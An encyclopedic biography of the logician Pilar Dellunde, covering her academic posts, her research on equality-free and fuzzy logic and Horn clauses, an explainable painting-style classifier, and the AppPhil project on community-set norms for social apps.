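# Pilar Dellunde: logician and philosopher of artificial intelligence

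## Who is Pilar Dellunde, and what posts has she held?

Maria Pilar Dellunde Clavé, who publishes as Pilar Dellunde, is a Catalan logician and philosopher of artificial intelligence. She is a full professor in the philosophy department of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB), where she has taught since 1989. For years she also worked with the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC), on the same campus. Her doctorate was in mathematical logic, and her later publications cover reasoning methods for AI, discrimination by algorithms, and AI systems for people with Down syndrome.

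Logic is fairly directly connected to the ethics of AI. Logic studies which statements must be true if certain others are. A good part of AI research has consisted of getting computers to work this out, by giving them facts and rules and letting them derive conclusions. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which rules it should follow, what should happen when two rules conflict, and whether a person can inspect the steps afterwards. When the system helps to decide who gets a loan or a job, those technical decisions are also ethical ones, and a logician can contribute to them. AQU Catalunya's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), the CV of Dellunde published by Catalonia's university quality agency, lists her research keywords as fuzzy logic, logics for artificial intelligence and model theory, but does not include ethics.

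### IIIA-CSIC and two ways of building AI

IIIA-CSIC is a public research centre in Bellaterra, outside Barcelona. It grew out of a small group that started work in 1985 and took its present form in 1994, when it moved from the coastal town of Blanes to the UAB campus. By 2024 it had 97 full-time staff and a budget of about €4.9 million, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its research groups include machine learning, logic and reasoning, and multiagent systems, in which several programs negotiate or cooperate with one another. Dellunde belonged to the logic group.

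Logic and machine learning offer two ways to build AI. Suppose a bank wants a program to screen loan applications. In symbolic AI, the logic-based approach, people write the rules, for example that an applicant qualifies if their income is above a certain sum and they have no unpaid debts. The program applies the rules to the facts of each case to derive an answer, and applicants can read the rules to see why they got it. In machine learning, engineers supply thousands of past applications and their outcomes instead of writing rules. A training procedure then adjusts the program's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs closely match those outcomes. Even the engineers may be unable to explain why a particular applicant failed.

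Machine learning has the advantage in tasks that people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a face in a photograph. It is also the basis of today's chatbots. Its weakness in the bank's case is that a program trained on past decisions may reproduce any prejudice in them. A symbolic program can be just as unfair if its rules are unfair, but a critic can then point to a specific rule. Researchers sometimes combine the two approaches. For example, the logic group at IIIA-CSIC has a project on misinformation in social media that uses both knowledge-based models and current language-processing methods.

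### Degrees and academic career

Dellunde studied at the Universitat de Barcelona, a separate institution from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). The UAB's research portal dates her first degree to July 1988, her master's dissertation to February 1992 and her doctorate to June 1996. Ramon Jansana supervised both the dissertation, *La Lògica Laa i els Models Finitament Determinats*, and the doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Model Theory of Equality-free Logic*, which concerns logic without a symbol for "is identical to".

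The Universitat de Barcelona gave Dellunde two prizes for outstanding graduates, one for her degree and another for her doctorate. Spanish universities call this prize a *premio extraordinario* (in Catalan, *premi extraordinari*). Her degree prize is dated 1992, the year of her dissertation and four years after the degree itself. The doctoral prize followed in 1996.

Dellunde began teaching at the UAB in 1989, a year after her first degree and seven years before her doctorate, and took charge of courses in logic, argumentation and the philosophy of AI. AQU Catalunya records that she had taught there for 31 years by February 2020. Spanish academics can submit their research for assessment in six-year blocks, and by then assessors had approved four of hers, covering 24 years.

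Between 1999 and 2001 Dellunde was a postdoctoral researcher in Paris, in the mathematical logic team of the CNRS, France's national research centre, at the Université Paris 7. She was later the UAB's vice-rector for research, before spending the academic year 2017–18 in Sydney as a visiting researcher with the Algorithmic Decision Theory group of Data61 and the University of New South Wales. This group's field was closer to computing than the pure logic of her Paris post. Algorithmic decision theory is the study of how a computer can work out good decisions, including collective ones such as the result of a vote.

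She holds the rank of *catedràtica*, the highest in the Spanish university system, in logic and philosophy of science. She had reached it by February 2020, but the CV gives no date for the promotion.

She kept working in pure logic as she took up other subjects. From March 2016 to February 2019 she coordinated the UAB's part in SYSMICS, a European staff-exchange project on substructural logics, which give up some of the rules of classical logic. She then led the UAB's part in a related project, MOSAIC, from September 2021 to April 2026. In 2018, she and Nardine Osman of IIIA-CSIC began AppPhil, a project on designing social network apps around their users' values.

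### Vice-rector for research, 2012–2016

Dellunde was vice-rector for research at the UAB from 2012 to 2016, the only management post on her CV. Vice-rectors at a Spanish university help the rector govern it, and each is responsible for one area of its work.

Today, the vice-rector for research at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) makes research policy, tries to attract and keep good researchers, and handles policy on research staff with the vice-rector for academic staff, according to the university's *Vice-Rector for Research*. The post also covers relations with legally separate research centres that work with the UAB, networks of research projects, and international mobility. This is only a rough guide to Dellunde's term, because the university has since changed the post's responsibilities. Her successor, Armand Sánchez, was responsible for knowledge transfer as well as research.

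As vice-rector, Dellunde sat on the board of the foundation that runs the UAB Research Park, which helps companies and public bodies use the discoveries of the university's research groups. The rector chaired the board, and the president of the Spanish National Research Council, to which IIIA-CSIC belongs, was one of its vice-presidents. Its members included representatives of Banco Santander and the wider business world. According to Parc de Recerca UAB's *Memòria d'activitats 2016*, Dellunde was a member until July 2016, when Sánchez took her seat. Margarita Arboix replaced Ferran Sancho as rector that month.

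The park's activities in 2016 illustrate the business of such a board, though the figures cover the whole year and Dellunde left about halfway through. The park advised 37 entrepreneurial projects and counted three new technology companies from the UAB. It set up a fund that offered up to €30,000 to bring a laboratory technology closer to the market. It also promoted ten research groups, including IIIA-CSIC, within TECNIO, the Catalan government's label for technology developers. As a university manager, Dellunde therefore had some responsibility for a body that was helping IIIA-CSIC find industrial partners.

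According to her CV, Dellunde was general chair of Kaleidoscope 2015, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications. She also sat on the consortium board of Effective Gender Equality in Research and the Academia, a project funded through a 2013 European call, but the CV gives no dates for her time on the board.

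### The link with IIIA-CSIC

Dellunde had a formal attachment to IIIA-CSIC, but it is unclear when it began. The earliest dated listing is in IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), which includes her in the research team of the logic and reasoning group, as does the report for 2024. An undated profile, IIIA-CSIC's *Logic and Reasoning Research Group*, lists her separately from the permanent staff as "Vinculated Staff", an over-literal translation of the Spanish *vinculado*, meaning linked or attached. The profile cites articles from 2023, so it is unlikely to be much older than the annual report.

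Her collaboration with people at the institute began much earlier. In 2012 she published an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with Santiago Ontañón, Lluís Godo and Enric Plaza, the last two of whom are research professors at IIIA-CSIC. AppPhil followed in 2018. Yet her CV of February 2020 mentions no position at the institute. Either the formal attachment came later or she did not think an unpaid or secondary affiliation worth listing, and the public record doesn't settle which. An undated page on the Universitat de Barcelona's analytic philosophy site, *Pilar Dellunde*, gives her an IIIA-CSIC e-mail address, which confirms the connection but not its date.

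On 26 December 2025, IIIA-CSIC's staff page, *Personal y estudiantes*, still listed Dellunde as one of four Adjunct Scientists. By 3 February 2026, the institute no longer listed her among its adjuncts. She is also absent from the English version of the page, *Staff & Students*, as it stood on 23 September 2026, and from the Catalan version, *Personal i estudiants*, as it stood on 23 November.

There appears to be no public notice of either the start or the end, and no stated reason for the change. Other outside names also disappeared from the institute's list, which included nine people from its associated units (university groups with a formal tie to it) in December 2025 and three by September 2026. She may have kept working with her colleagues there after January, since MOSAIC, which IIIA-CSIC coordinates and in which she led the UAB's part, ran until the end of April 2026.

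### Roles in Catalan research bodies

Dellunde has done a fair amount of evaluation work for public research funders. According to her CV, she evaluated research in 2009 for AGAUR, the Catalan agency that manages university and research grants. She was also an evaluator for the European Science Foundation in 2010, the Flemish research foundation FWO in 2018, and both the European Commission and the Argentine fund FONCyT in 2019. AQU Catalunya, which assesses the quality of Catalan universities and their degrees, published her CV under a transparency standard for its assessment procedures. This suggests that she has taken part in them, although the CV does not mention a particular AQU panel.

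As of February 2020, Dellunde chaired the monitoring committee of the doctoral programme in pure and applied logic, which is coordinated by the Universitat de Barcelona, where she trained. The university's *Pilar Dellunde i Clavé* also lists her among the doctoral faculty of another programme, in the branch for philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Neither her CV nor her UAB profile mentions a role in the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence (ACIA), the Catalan observatory for AI ethics (OEIAC) or Barcelona's advisory council on AI.

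Dellunde belongs to the team of the UAB-Cruïlla chair on AI in music and the arts. This kind of chair, a *cátedra*, is a funded research programme, not a professor's post. The programme is a partnership between the UAB and Barcelona Events Musicals, the company behind the Cruïlla music festival. The company contributes €200,000, according to the Cátedra UAB-Cruïlla, and the university contributes €600,000, which it won in a national competition for AI chairs.

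Fernando Vilariño, a professor of computer science at the UAB, directs the programme, and Dellunde is one of 24 investigators under him. At least eight of the others work at IIIA-CSIC, including Osman and the institute's director, Carles Sierra. The chair's website lists a term from March 2024 to December 2026, while the UAB portal lists the project as running from January 2023 to June 2027. The website describes the agreement between the two partners, so the longer period may be that of the public grant.

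In July 2026 the chair tested new technologies with the public over the four days of the festival, in an initiative led by Vilariño and the Computer Vision Center, a research centre at the UAB (Computer Vision Center, *Cruïlla Festival Becomes a Citizen Innovation Space to Explore Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The team is so large that it is hard to tell from membership alone what Dellunde herself contributes. However, the programme in Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *19 October* lists her on a public round table about the advantages and disadvantages of AI in music, with the music technologist Sergi Jordà. Universitat Pompeu Fabra, where Jordà works, dates his appearance at the UAB's innovation week to October 2023, five months before the agreement with the festival's organisers took effect.

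## What is her work in logic about?

In much of her work in logic, Dellunde studies the effects of changing the language of reasoning by removing a symbol, allowing only rules of a certain form, or letting statements be partly true. Her CV from AQU Catalunya lists five of her works. A 1996 article deals with rules in a language without an equality sign, and articles from 2012 and 2018 deal with fuzzy logic. The other two works apply logic to machine learning and to the classification of paintings.

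### Logic without equality

Her doctorate was in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which mathematical structures make given sentences true. A structure is a collection of objects with their properties and relations. A family tree, for example, consists of people and the relation "is a parent of". The sentence "everyone has a parent in the tree" is false in every finite family tree, because the oldest person in the tree has no parent in it.

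Model theorists usually work in first-order logic. This language has words for "and", "not", "every object" and "some object", symbols for properties and relations, and normally a symbol for "is identical to". Dellunde i Clavé (1996), in *Contribucions a la teoria de models de la lògica sense identitat*, studied first-order logic without the identity symbol and coined the name "equality-free logic" for it.

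One structure might contain a single object, a, which has the property P, and another might contain two objects, b and c, which both have P. The sentence "there are two different things", or ∃x∃y(x ≠ y), is true only in the larger structure, but it needs an equality sign. Without that sign, no sentence is true in one structure and false in the other, because mapping both b and c to a pairs every object in either structure with one that has exactly the same properties. Logicians call this kind of map a strict homomorphism. Casanovas, Dellunde and Jansana (1996) note in *On Elementary Equivalence for Equality-free Logic* that two structures make the same equality-free sentences true whenever such a map takes one onto the whole of the other.

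So a language without equality can't express how many objects there are when those objects are otherwise alike. It can't even force a structure to be finite, since adding infinitely many duplicates of an object never changes the truth value of an equality-free sentence.

The thesis makes use of this weakness by applying an idea from Leibniz, who held that things with all their properties in common are the same thing. Two objects are indistinguishable if they have the same properties and stand in the same relations to everything else in the structure. Merging all indistinguishable objects produces a smaller structure, the reduction. In the example above, the reduction of the two-object structure has one object. Two structures are "relatives" if their reductions have the same form (are isomorphic), and Dellunde i Clavé shows that this relation plays the role in equality-free logic that isomorphism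 plays in ordinary logic.

One of the thesis's main theorems shows that a first-order sentence can be written without the equality sign exactly when it stays true whenever indistinguishable objects are merged or duplicates are added. "There are two different things" cannot be written this way, because merging b and c makes it false.

Some theories lose nothing when equality is removed from the language, because they can define it from what remains. In a strict ordering such as the whole numbers under "less than", x and y are identical exactly when neither is less than the other. The thesis proves that a theory can define equality in this way if and only if none of its models contains two indistinguishable objects.

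*Equality-free saturated models* (2003) returns to another topic from Dellunde's thesis, very rich structures that contain an object for every description compatible with them. These structures behave oddly without equality. In a language with only a list of properties P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, each object is determined by its set of properties once indistinguishable objects are merged, so the largest possible reduced structure has one object for each set. In ordinary first-order logic, by contrast, a theory with an infinite model has no limit on the size of its models.

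### Horn clauses

A Horn clause is a rule of the form "if these conditions all hold, then this one conclusion holds". The bank's loan rule, with its conditions on income and debts, is an example. A Horn clause can also be a prohibition ("nobody may approve their own loan"), but it can't offer a choice of conclusions, as in "every applicant is either a saver or a borrower". Computers handle Horn clauses well because they can go from one conclusion to the next without exploring alternatives. Logic programming, in which a program consists of rules and facts, relies on these clauses.

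Dellunde first became interested in equality-free logic because of Horn clauses. The rules of a logical system are Horn clauses that need no equality sign. For example, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B" becomes "if x is provable and 'if x then y' is provable, then y is provable." A general theorem about equality-free Horn clauses therefore applies to a great many logical systems.

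In 1996 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published such a theorem in Dellunde and Jansana's *Some characterization theorems for infinitary universal Horn logic without equality*, whose results also form the last chapter of her thesis. It concerns classes of structures, and it identifies those that one can define by equality-free Horn clauses that apply to all objects. They are exactly the classes that one can't leave by any of these operations:

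- merging indistinguishable objects;
- adding indistinguishable duplicates;
- discarding some of the objects (and keeping a substructure);
- combining several structures into a reduced product.

The simplest reduced product is the direct product. Its objects are lists with one object from each of the original structures, and a list has a property exactly when every object in it does. If a Horn clause is true in all the original structures, it is also true in their product. When a list meets all the clause's conditions, so does each object in it. Each object then satisfies the conclusion, and so the list does too. "Everything is P or Q", however, can be true in the original structures and false in their product. Suppose one structure contains a single object, which is P but not Q, and another contains a single object, which is Q but not P. The sentence is true in both, but their product contains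 one list, which is neither P nor Q. So no set of equality-free Horn clauses is equivalent to that sentence.

The theorem covers both first-order logic and languages with infinitely long sentences. Raimon Elgueta had independently proved the first-order case for rules that always have a conclusion in a 1994 dissertation. Dellunde and Jansana described a neighbouring field in algebra as partly "a disguised study of universal Horn logic without equality", because logicians in the two fields had been working on some of the same problems under different names.

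### Fuzzy logic

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, "this painting is dark" might be true to degree 0.8 and "this painting is bluish" to degree 0.7. These degrees reflect the vagueness of the words "dark" and "bluish", not uncertainty about the painting, so they aren't probabilities.

Reasoning with degrees requires a rule for "and". One such rule, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives a conjunction of statements with degrees x and y the degree max(0, x + y − 1). "Dark and bluish" is then true to degree 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. The two statements fall 0.2 and 0.3 short of full truth, so their conjunction falls 0.5 short. Gödel logic instead takes the smaller of the two degrees, here 0.7, and product logic multiplies them, which gives 0.56.

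Under Łukasiewicz's rule, joining a statement to itself can give a less true result. If A is true to degree 0.8, "A and A" is true only to degree 0.6, whereas in classical logic "A" and "A and A" are interchangeable. This makes Łukasiewicz logic one of the substructural logics, the subject of the SYSMICS ("Syntax Meets Semantics") project. The project looked for connections between the formal rules of such logics and the structures that interpret them. Its successor, MOSAIC, is about modal logics, which add what the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona calls "modes of truth", such as being necessarily true or possibly true.

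Much of her work in fuzzy logic asks how far model theory carries over to structures in which objects have properties to a degree. If three members of a club are active to degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, then "every member is active" has degree 0.4 and "some member is active" has degree 0.9. Classical model theorists classify structures by the sentences true in them, and call two structures elementarily equivalent if these are the same. Dellunde, García-Cerdaña and Noguera (2018), in *Back-and-forth systems for fuzzy first-order models*, showed that this one notion splits into three:

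- elementary equivalence: the same sentences count as true in both structures (in some fuzzy logics, degrees below the maximum count as true);
- filter-strong equivalence: in addition, each sentence that counts as true has the same degree in both;
- strong equivalence: every sentence, whether or not it counts as true, has the same degree in both.

With only two truth values, the three coincide, but they can differ in Gödel logic. Suppose one structure contains a single object that has P to degree 0.5, and another contains a single object that has P to degree 0.4. The same sentences are fully true in both structures, because only the order of the degrees matters in Gödel logic and both numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1. Yet "something has P" is true to degree 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other, so the structures aren't strongly equivalent.

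Classical logicians often prove that two structures are equivalent by a back-and-forth method. One player picks an object from either structure, and a second player has to find a matching object in the other, so that all the relations among the objects chosen so far agree. If a match is always available, however many rounds they play, the structures are equivalent. Dellunde and colleagues adapted the method by requiring matches for truth degrees as well as for objects. They also gave a version for sentences of limited complexity. Their conditions are sufficient for equivalence, but structures that don't meet them may still be equivalent.

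The same three authors had published *Löwenheim–Skolem theorems for non-classical first-order algebraizable logics* in 2016. The classical Löwenheim–Skolem theorems concern the sizes of the infinite structures that can satisfy a theory, and the article extends them to a broad family of logics that includes the fuzzy ones. *On elementary equivalence in fuzzy predicate logics* (Dellunde i Clavé and Esteva Massaguer, 2013) solved a problem that the Czech logicians Petr Hájek and Petr Cintula had left open in 2006.

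Some results about fuzzy structures follow directly from classical logic, because one can translate a fuzzy structure into a classical one by treating the truth degrees as extra objects. But the translation changes the pattern of "every" and "some" in a sentence, as Badia, Costa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Syntactic characterizations of classes of first-order structures in mathematical fuzzy logic*, so it doesn't help prove theorems about that pattern.

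Dellunde wrote that article with three colleagues. It proves two theorems of this kind. One is a fuzzy version of the Łoś–Tarski theorem, by which a sentence stays true whenever objects are removed exactly when it is equivalent to one that only makes claims about every object. For example, two such sentences define weighted graphs, which are networks whose links have strengths: no point has a link to itself, and a link from x to y is as strong as the link from y to x. Both remain true if some of the points are removed. The proofs need a fixed, finite set of truth degrees because, with infinitely many, compactness can fail. Compactness is the principle that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. Badia and colleagues regard this as a mild restriction in practice, since prominent examples of weighted structures in computer science use finitely many values.

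Vicent Costa, another of the four and a colleague in the UAB's philosophy department, is the co-author whose work with Dellunde most directly connects her fuzzy logic with her thesis. In *On the existence of Free Models in Fuzzy Universal Horn Classes* (2016), they proved that every consistent set of equality-free fuzzy Horn clauses has a Herbrand model, a model whose objects are the names and expressions of the language itself. This is useful for programming because a computer running a logic program has only those expressions to work with.

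### Agents that learn, argue and disagree

Dellunde has also used logic to design software agents, which are programs that pursue goals and interact with other programs. *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents* (2012), which she wrote with Isaac Pinyol, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Mario Paolucci, concerns an agent that has to choose a partner, such as a seller in an online market. The agent may have bought from the seller before, and may also have reports from other buyers. Its own experience can conflict with those reports, for example if a seller with a good reputation has sent it broken goods.

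Dellunde and three colleagues started from an existing reputation model, Repage, which separates an agent's own evaluations from reports of what others think. They expressed its output in a probabilistic logic of belief and connected that logic to the agent's goals and plans. They thereby designed an agent whose choice of partner follows from explicit premises, including one about how much weight to give hearsay. Their example shows that the parts fit together, but it does not show that such agents choose better partners.

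Her article of the same year with Ontañón, Godo and Plaza is about learning a concept from examples. Suppose one agent has seen only edible white mushrooms and concludes that white mushrooms are edible. This conclusion is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable on the evidence so far but a single poisonous white mushroom would overturn it. A second agent may have seen one. The article first gives a logical account of which generalisations a set of examples supports, and then describes how agents can exchange arguments and counterexamples and revise their generalisations in response. The main result is that the agents reach the same theories as a single agent could have reached with all the examples, so in principle they can learn from one another's data without first putting it all in one place.

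Arguments also differ in strength. *Probabilistic Argumentation* (2021), by Dellunde, Godo and Amanda Vidal, treats an argument as a pair, a support and a conclusion, and measures its strength by the conditional probability of the conclusion given the support. If 70% of patients with a certain symptom have an infection, the argument from the symptom to the infection has strength 0.7. An argument from a negative blood test may attack that argument and defeat it. The paper defines attack and defeat on this basis, so that one can work out which arguments stand. Subtitled "A Preliminary Report", it offers a framework, not a tested system.

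Belief merging tries to combine several sources that contradict one another into a single consistent set of beliefs. This is harder with Horn clauses. Suppose one engineer reports that the pump is broken and the valve is fine, while another reports the reverse. A natural compromise is that exactly one of the two is broken, but no set of Horn clauses is equivalent to that. If a set of Horn clauses is true in two situations, it is also true in the situation where only the facts common to both hold, which here is one where nothing is broken. Keeping the merged beliefs in the convenient Horn form therefore requires a special method of merging.

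Dellunde's 2020 paper characterises such methods for a many-valued language, in which a rule can contain conditions like "the pressure is at least 3 on a scale of 5". Researchers in this field typically characterise methods by setting requirements that any reasonable merging should meet, for example that it should simply combine the beliefs of sources that don't conflict. They then identify the methods that meet these requirements, usually as ways of ranking possible situations by how well they fit the reports. Her 2024 article, *Belief Horn merging operators*, adds implementations and further characterisations.

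### A classifier of painting styles

Costa and Dellunde worked with Zoe Falomir, then at the University of Bremen, on a program that uses fuzzy Horn clauses to classify paintings as Baroque, Impressionist or Post-Impressionist. Their paper *The logical style painting classifier based on Horn clauses and explanations (ℓ-SHE)*, published in final form in 2021, describes three versions of the program, which use Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product logic, each with added symbols for particular degrees of truth.

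The program describes a painting's colours in words a person would use, instead of raw pixel values. From this description it obtains the degree to which the painting has each colour trait that the researchers considered typical of a style. The rules are Horn clauses, such as "if a painting has these traits, then it is Baroque", and each has a number for the degree to which it holds. The program combines the degrees using the "and" of the chosen logic and picks whichever of the three styles has the highest result. It explains its answer by giving the traits that led to it. The researchers wrote the program in SWI-Prolog, a programming language in which programs are lists of Horn clauses, so the rules that a reader sees are very nearly the code that runs.

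They tested it on 90 paintings from a collection called QArt and on another 247. In an article for the general public, Roca-Martín, Costa and colleagues (2021), including Dellunde, conceded that this way of designing algorithms isn't the best for classifying accurately. They called its results satisfactory and put more weight on interaction with users and on explanation. Accepting lower accuracy for those benefits is reasonable in a museum guide, but perhaps less so in a program whose mistakes make somebody lose a job.

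The loss of accuracy from making a classifier explainable may also be smaller than it first appeared. Costa, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, again including Falomir and Dellunde, presented a successor called ANYXI in *An art painting style explainable classifier grounded on logical and commonsense reasoning* (2023). It sets the parameters of its logical formulas automatically and has a method for breaking ties between styles. They reported that it was more accurate than earlier explainable classifiers of painting styles and about as accurate as classifiers that give no explanations.

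As with the bank's written rules, a critic can trace a mistake, such as a dark night scene by Van Gogh classed as Baroque, to a particular rule. But the program's explanation covers only what is in its rules, and ℓ-SHE's rules are about colour. It leaves out brushwork, subject and date, though an art historian would surely begin with some of them. A list of traits also doesn't justify the definition of the style, which came from people.

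The choice of logic is also easy to overlook. As an invented example, suppose a painting has two Baroque traits to degrees 0.8 and 0.7 and two Impressionist traits to degrees 0.95 and 0.6, and all the rules hold fully.

| Logic | Baroque | Impressionist | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 0.55 | Impressionist |
| Gödel | 0.70 | 0.60 | Baroque |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.57 | Impressionist |

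The painting, the traits and the rules are the same in every row. Telling a viewer that the painting is Baroque because of its two Baroque traits accurately describes how the Gödel version classifies it, but gives the viewer no reason to prefer Gödel's "and" to the others.

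## How did she move from logic to the ethics of AI?

Dellunde does not seem to have published an explanation of how she came to work on the ethics of AI. The dates of her projects and papers show roughly when she began this work, but they reveal little about why.

The earliest clear sign of this move is a grant from a 2017 funding call, which she and Nardine Osman won for AppPhil, their project on social network apps. AppPhil started on 30 April 2018, during her year in Sydney. The date of the call suggests she was planning the project before she arrived, or soon after, so the specialists in automated decisions whom she met there probably did not prompt it.

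Her 2012 paper on reputation may have helped lead her from logic to the ethics of AI. It dealt with a software agent that has to decide whom to trust, and AppPhil's test case was an app with much the same task. One of her co-authors on the paper, Jordi Sabater-Mir, works at IIIA-CSIC, as Osman does. This is only a plausible guess, since nothing in the public record links the two projects.

AppPhil ended on 30 April 2021. Dellunde's article on algorithmic discrimination followed in 2023. That September she joined a project on robots in nursing homes led by Miquel Domènech of the UAB, who had won funding for work on the ethics of care robots in the same 2017 call. She kept working in logic during these years, publishing papers on belief merging and probabilistic argumentation.

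The closest thing to a statement from Dellunde is the description of her undergraduate course in UAB's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). After a question about whether AI requires alternative logics, it reads: "All the intelligence of the humanities is needed to face these new challenges." This is a reason for philosophers in general to work on AI, with logic as part of what they contribute, but it doesn't explain what drew Dellunde to the subject.

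### The AppPhil project

The project's full name was "Applied Philosophy for the Value-Based Design of Social Network Apps". RecerCaixa, a research programme of the "la Caixa" banking foundation and Catalonia's public universities, awarded it €86,283.02. This was presumably the maximum, since four of the 20 projects in the call received exactly this sum and none received more. CSIC's *AppPhil* lists the institute's share as €45,074.88, which would leave about €41,200 for the UAB. The budget was small for three years, perhaps enough for one junior researcher.

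Dellunde led the team's work at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB), and Osman led it at IIIA-CSIC. According to the UAB, the team also included the philosophers David Casacuberta, Àngel Puyol and Jordi Vallverdú, the computer scientist Christian Blum and one grant-holder.

The company that makes an app normally decides its rules, and users can accept them or leave. AppPhil aimed to let a community set the rules of its own software and change them as its values changed. CSIC's *Applied Philosophy for the Value-Based Design of Social Network Apps (AppPhil)* lists what this would take: understanding which values matter to the community, working out formally how values relate to norms, and finding a formal language for norms that people can understand and discuss.

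Norms are necessary because a value alone gives a programmer very little guidance. Everyone in a community may care about privacy, but the app still has to either show or hide each member's phone number. A norm such as "members may see a volunteer's number only after accepting the offer of help" specifies when to show it. The same value can support many different norms, and a norm that serves one value may harm another.

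The most detailed description of the approach is a position paper that AppPhil helped to fund. Osman and Sierra (2018), in *Responsible Technologies*, proposed a cycle with four stages:

1. Members discuss their needs, values and norms in ordinary language and agree on them.
2. A program translates the agreement into logic and checks it for contradictions.
3. Another program turns the formal norms into working code.
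4. The app enforces them.

Dellunde did not co-write the paper, so it is better evidence of the project's ideas than of her own. But the second stage is close to her training. Osman and Sierra wanted to build on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which she was teaching at the UAB by 2019. They noted that logicians had written a lot about norms but almost nothing about values.

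### From a value to a rule in uHelp

uHelp is a mobile app for asking for and giving help with everyday tasks. A parent who needs someone to collect a child from school posts a request, and says how much trust and how close a friendship the task requires. The app then passes the request through the parent's network, to friends, friends of friends and so on, looking for volunteers who meet those conditions. Osman and Sierra had helped to develop it and had tested it with a community of single parents in Barcelona.

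They used it for an invented example. Sofia needs someone to take her daughter from school to a karate class, and David volunteers. The school complains that the authorisation Sofia signed lacks his identity card number. That evening she proposes that uHelp add this number to members' profiles.

In the discussion, one member objects that the change would harm privacy, while another supports it because it would make the children safer. The system sorts the arguments into a graph and reports that 55% of members rank security above privacy, so the proposal may pass but would leave 45% dissatisfied. The members eventually agree on two norms: adding an identity card number is optional, and the app won't ask members without one to collect children from schools.

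The second norm comes from the value of security. Written in the style of deontic logic, it might look like this:

SchoolPickup(r) ∧ NoID(m) → F Ask(r, m)

Here r is a request, m is a member and F means "it is forbidden that". In words, if the request is for a school pick-up and the member has given no number, the app must not ask that member. The rule has the form of the Horn clauses that Dellunde had studied for years.

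A new field marked "optional" then appears in each profile in the app. When the task is a school pick-up, the search for volunteers skips members who have left the field empty, but they still receive requests to fetch groceries.

An app can enforce this norm strictly because it controls whom it asks. It can't stop a volunteer from arriving late or being rude. Osman and Sierra suggested that members also choose penalties for such behavior, such as a lower trust score. A community might decide, for example, to punish lateness more severely when the task involves a waiting child than when it involves groceries. They also mentioned the argument that software shouldn't enforce every norm it can, because people keep their autonomy only if they are able to break a rule.

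### When values conflict or change

The identity card example shows most of the project's answer to conflicting values. A bare majority could have made the number compulsory. Instead, the members found a norm that both sides could accept, even though they still disagreed about which value matters more. This is an advantage of arguing about norms, since people who will never agree on how important privacy is may still agree to make a field optional. However, under this compromise, the members who care most about privacy lose the chance to help with one kind of task.

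The logical translation is supposed to catch conflicts that members overlook. Suppose the community already had a norm that the app must ask every trusted member about every request. The new norm would contradict it, so the program would alert the members that they can't keep both, and they would return to the discussion.

When values change, any member can restart the cycle by proposing a new rule. Osman and Sierra also wanted the software to check for signs that the rules needed revision, such as a fall in cooperation or a rise in complaints.

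A community can still agree on something unethical or illegal, a problem that IIIA-CSIC's *Ethics and AI* calls "wrongful agreements" and leaves for further study with ethicists and lawyers. Osman and Sierra thought that some values, such as the protection of minorities, might have to be exempt from voting, and they left it to philosophers and lawyers to help determine which. But outsiders would then limit what the community may decide, which weakens the promise to put people in control of their technology. Osman and Sierra also suggested that votes from trusted members might count for more, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

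Osman and Sierra's proposal also gives no vote to some of the people affected. Value-sensitive design, an older approach from the social sciences, has designers consider everyone a technology affects, whether or not they use it. Osman and Sierra presented their proposal as a step beyond this because users would decide for themselves, without a designer. However, Sofia's daughter and the school, which a designer might have consulted first, have no vote in uHelp, even though the dispute is about the child's safety.

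### What the project produced

In 2018, the self-changing version of uHelp was a vision that Osman and Sierra illustrated with mock-up screens. They doubted that software could fully automate the last three stages in general, but thought it might be possible for an online community like this one. There is no public sign that AppPhil built the self-changing version. CSIC's leaflet *uHelp* (2024) shows that the app was still available for licensing three years after AppPhil ended. The leaflet describes the search by trust and friendship, but not a way for members to rewrite the rules.

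The theory also took longer to develop than the project lasted. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) set out a formal model of human values for computers to use, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had attempted one before. Osman had co-led AppPhil, so the project presumably hadn't produced such a model by 2021. AppPhil is probably best described as an early, cheap exploration of a question that others at IIIA-CSIC later studied with far more money. Osman (2025) lists two later projects on AI and values, with budgets of €1.9 million and €3.9 million, and a doctoral student who uses large language models to turn written norms into formal ones. In 2018 that translation had looked so hard that Osman and Sierra planned a fallback, a restricted form of English or Spanish that users would have to learn.

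Dellunde does not appear among the authors of this later work on values. She and Osman are still colleagues in the UAB-Cruïlla chair.

### Her course on the philosophy of AI

Dellunde's teaching is a more continuous record of her interests than AppPhil is. "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence" is an optional course for third- and fourth-year philosophy students at the UAB, with no prerequisites. Its description opens with the question of whether a machine can be creative, think or have emotions. Students also discuss whether a general AI is possible and what ethical limits should apply to the uses of AI.

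In 2019–20, while AppPhil was running, the course already covered algorithmic biases and "ethics and social robotics", alongside modal, temporal, epistemic, deontic and fuzzy logic for AI. It is unclear how much time ethics took. The English guide gives 50 hours to a seminar on social robotics and ethical limits and 25 to knowledge representation, but UAB's *Filosofia de la intel·ligència artificial* (2019), the version in the language of the classes, reverses these figures.

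The readings included Alan Turing's 1950 article on whether machines can think, textbooks on modal logic, and Nick Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, which covers the philosophy behind fuzzy logic. Students also read *The Vestigial Heart*, a novel by the roboticist Carme Torras that comes with teaching material on robot ethics in its English edition. They read science fiction in a group and did exercises based on it in a "philosophical creativity" workshop.

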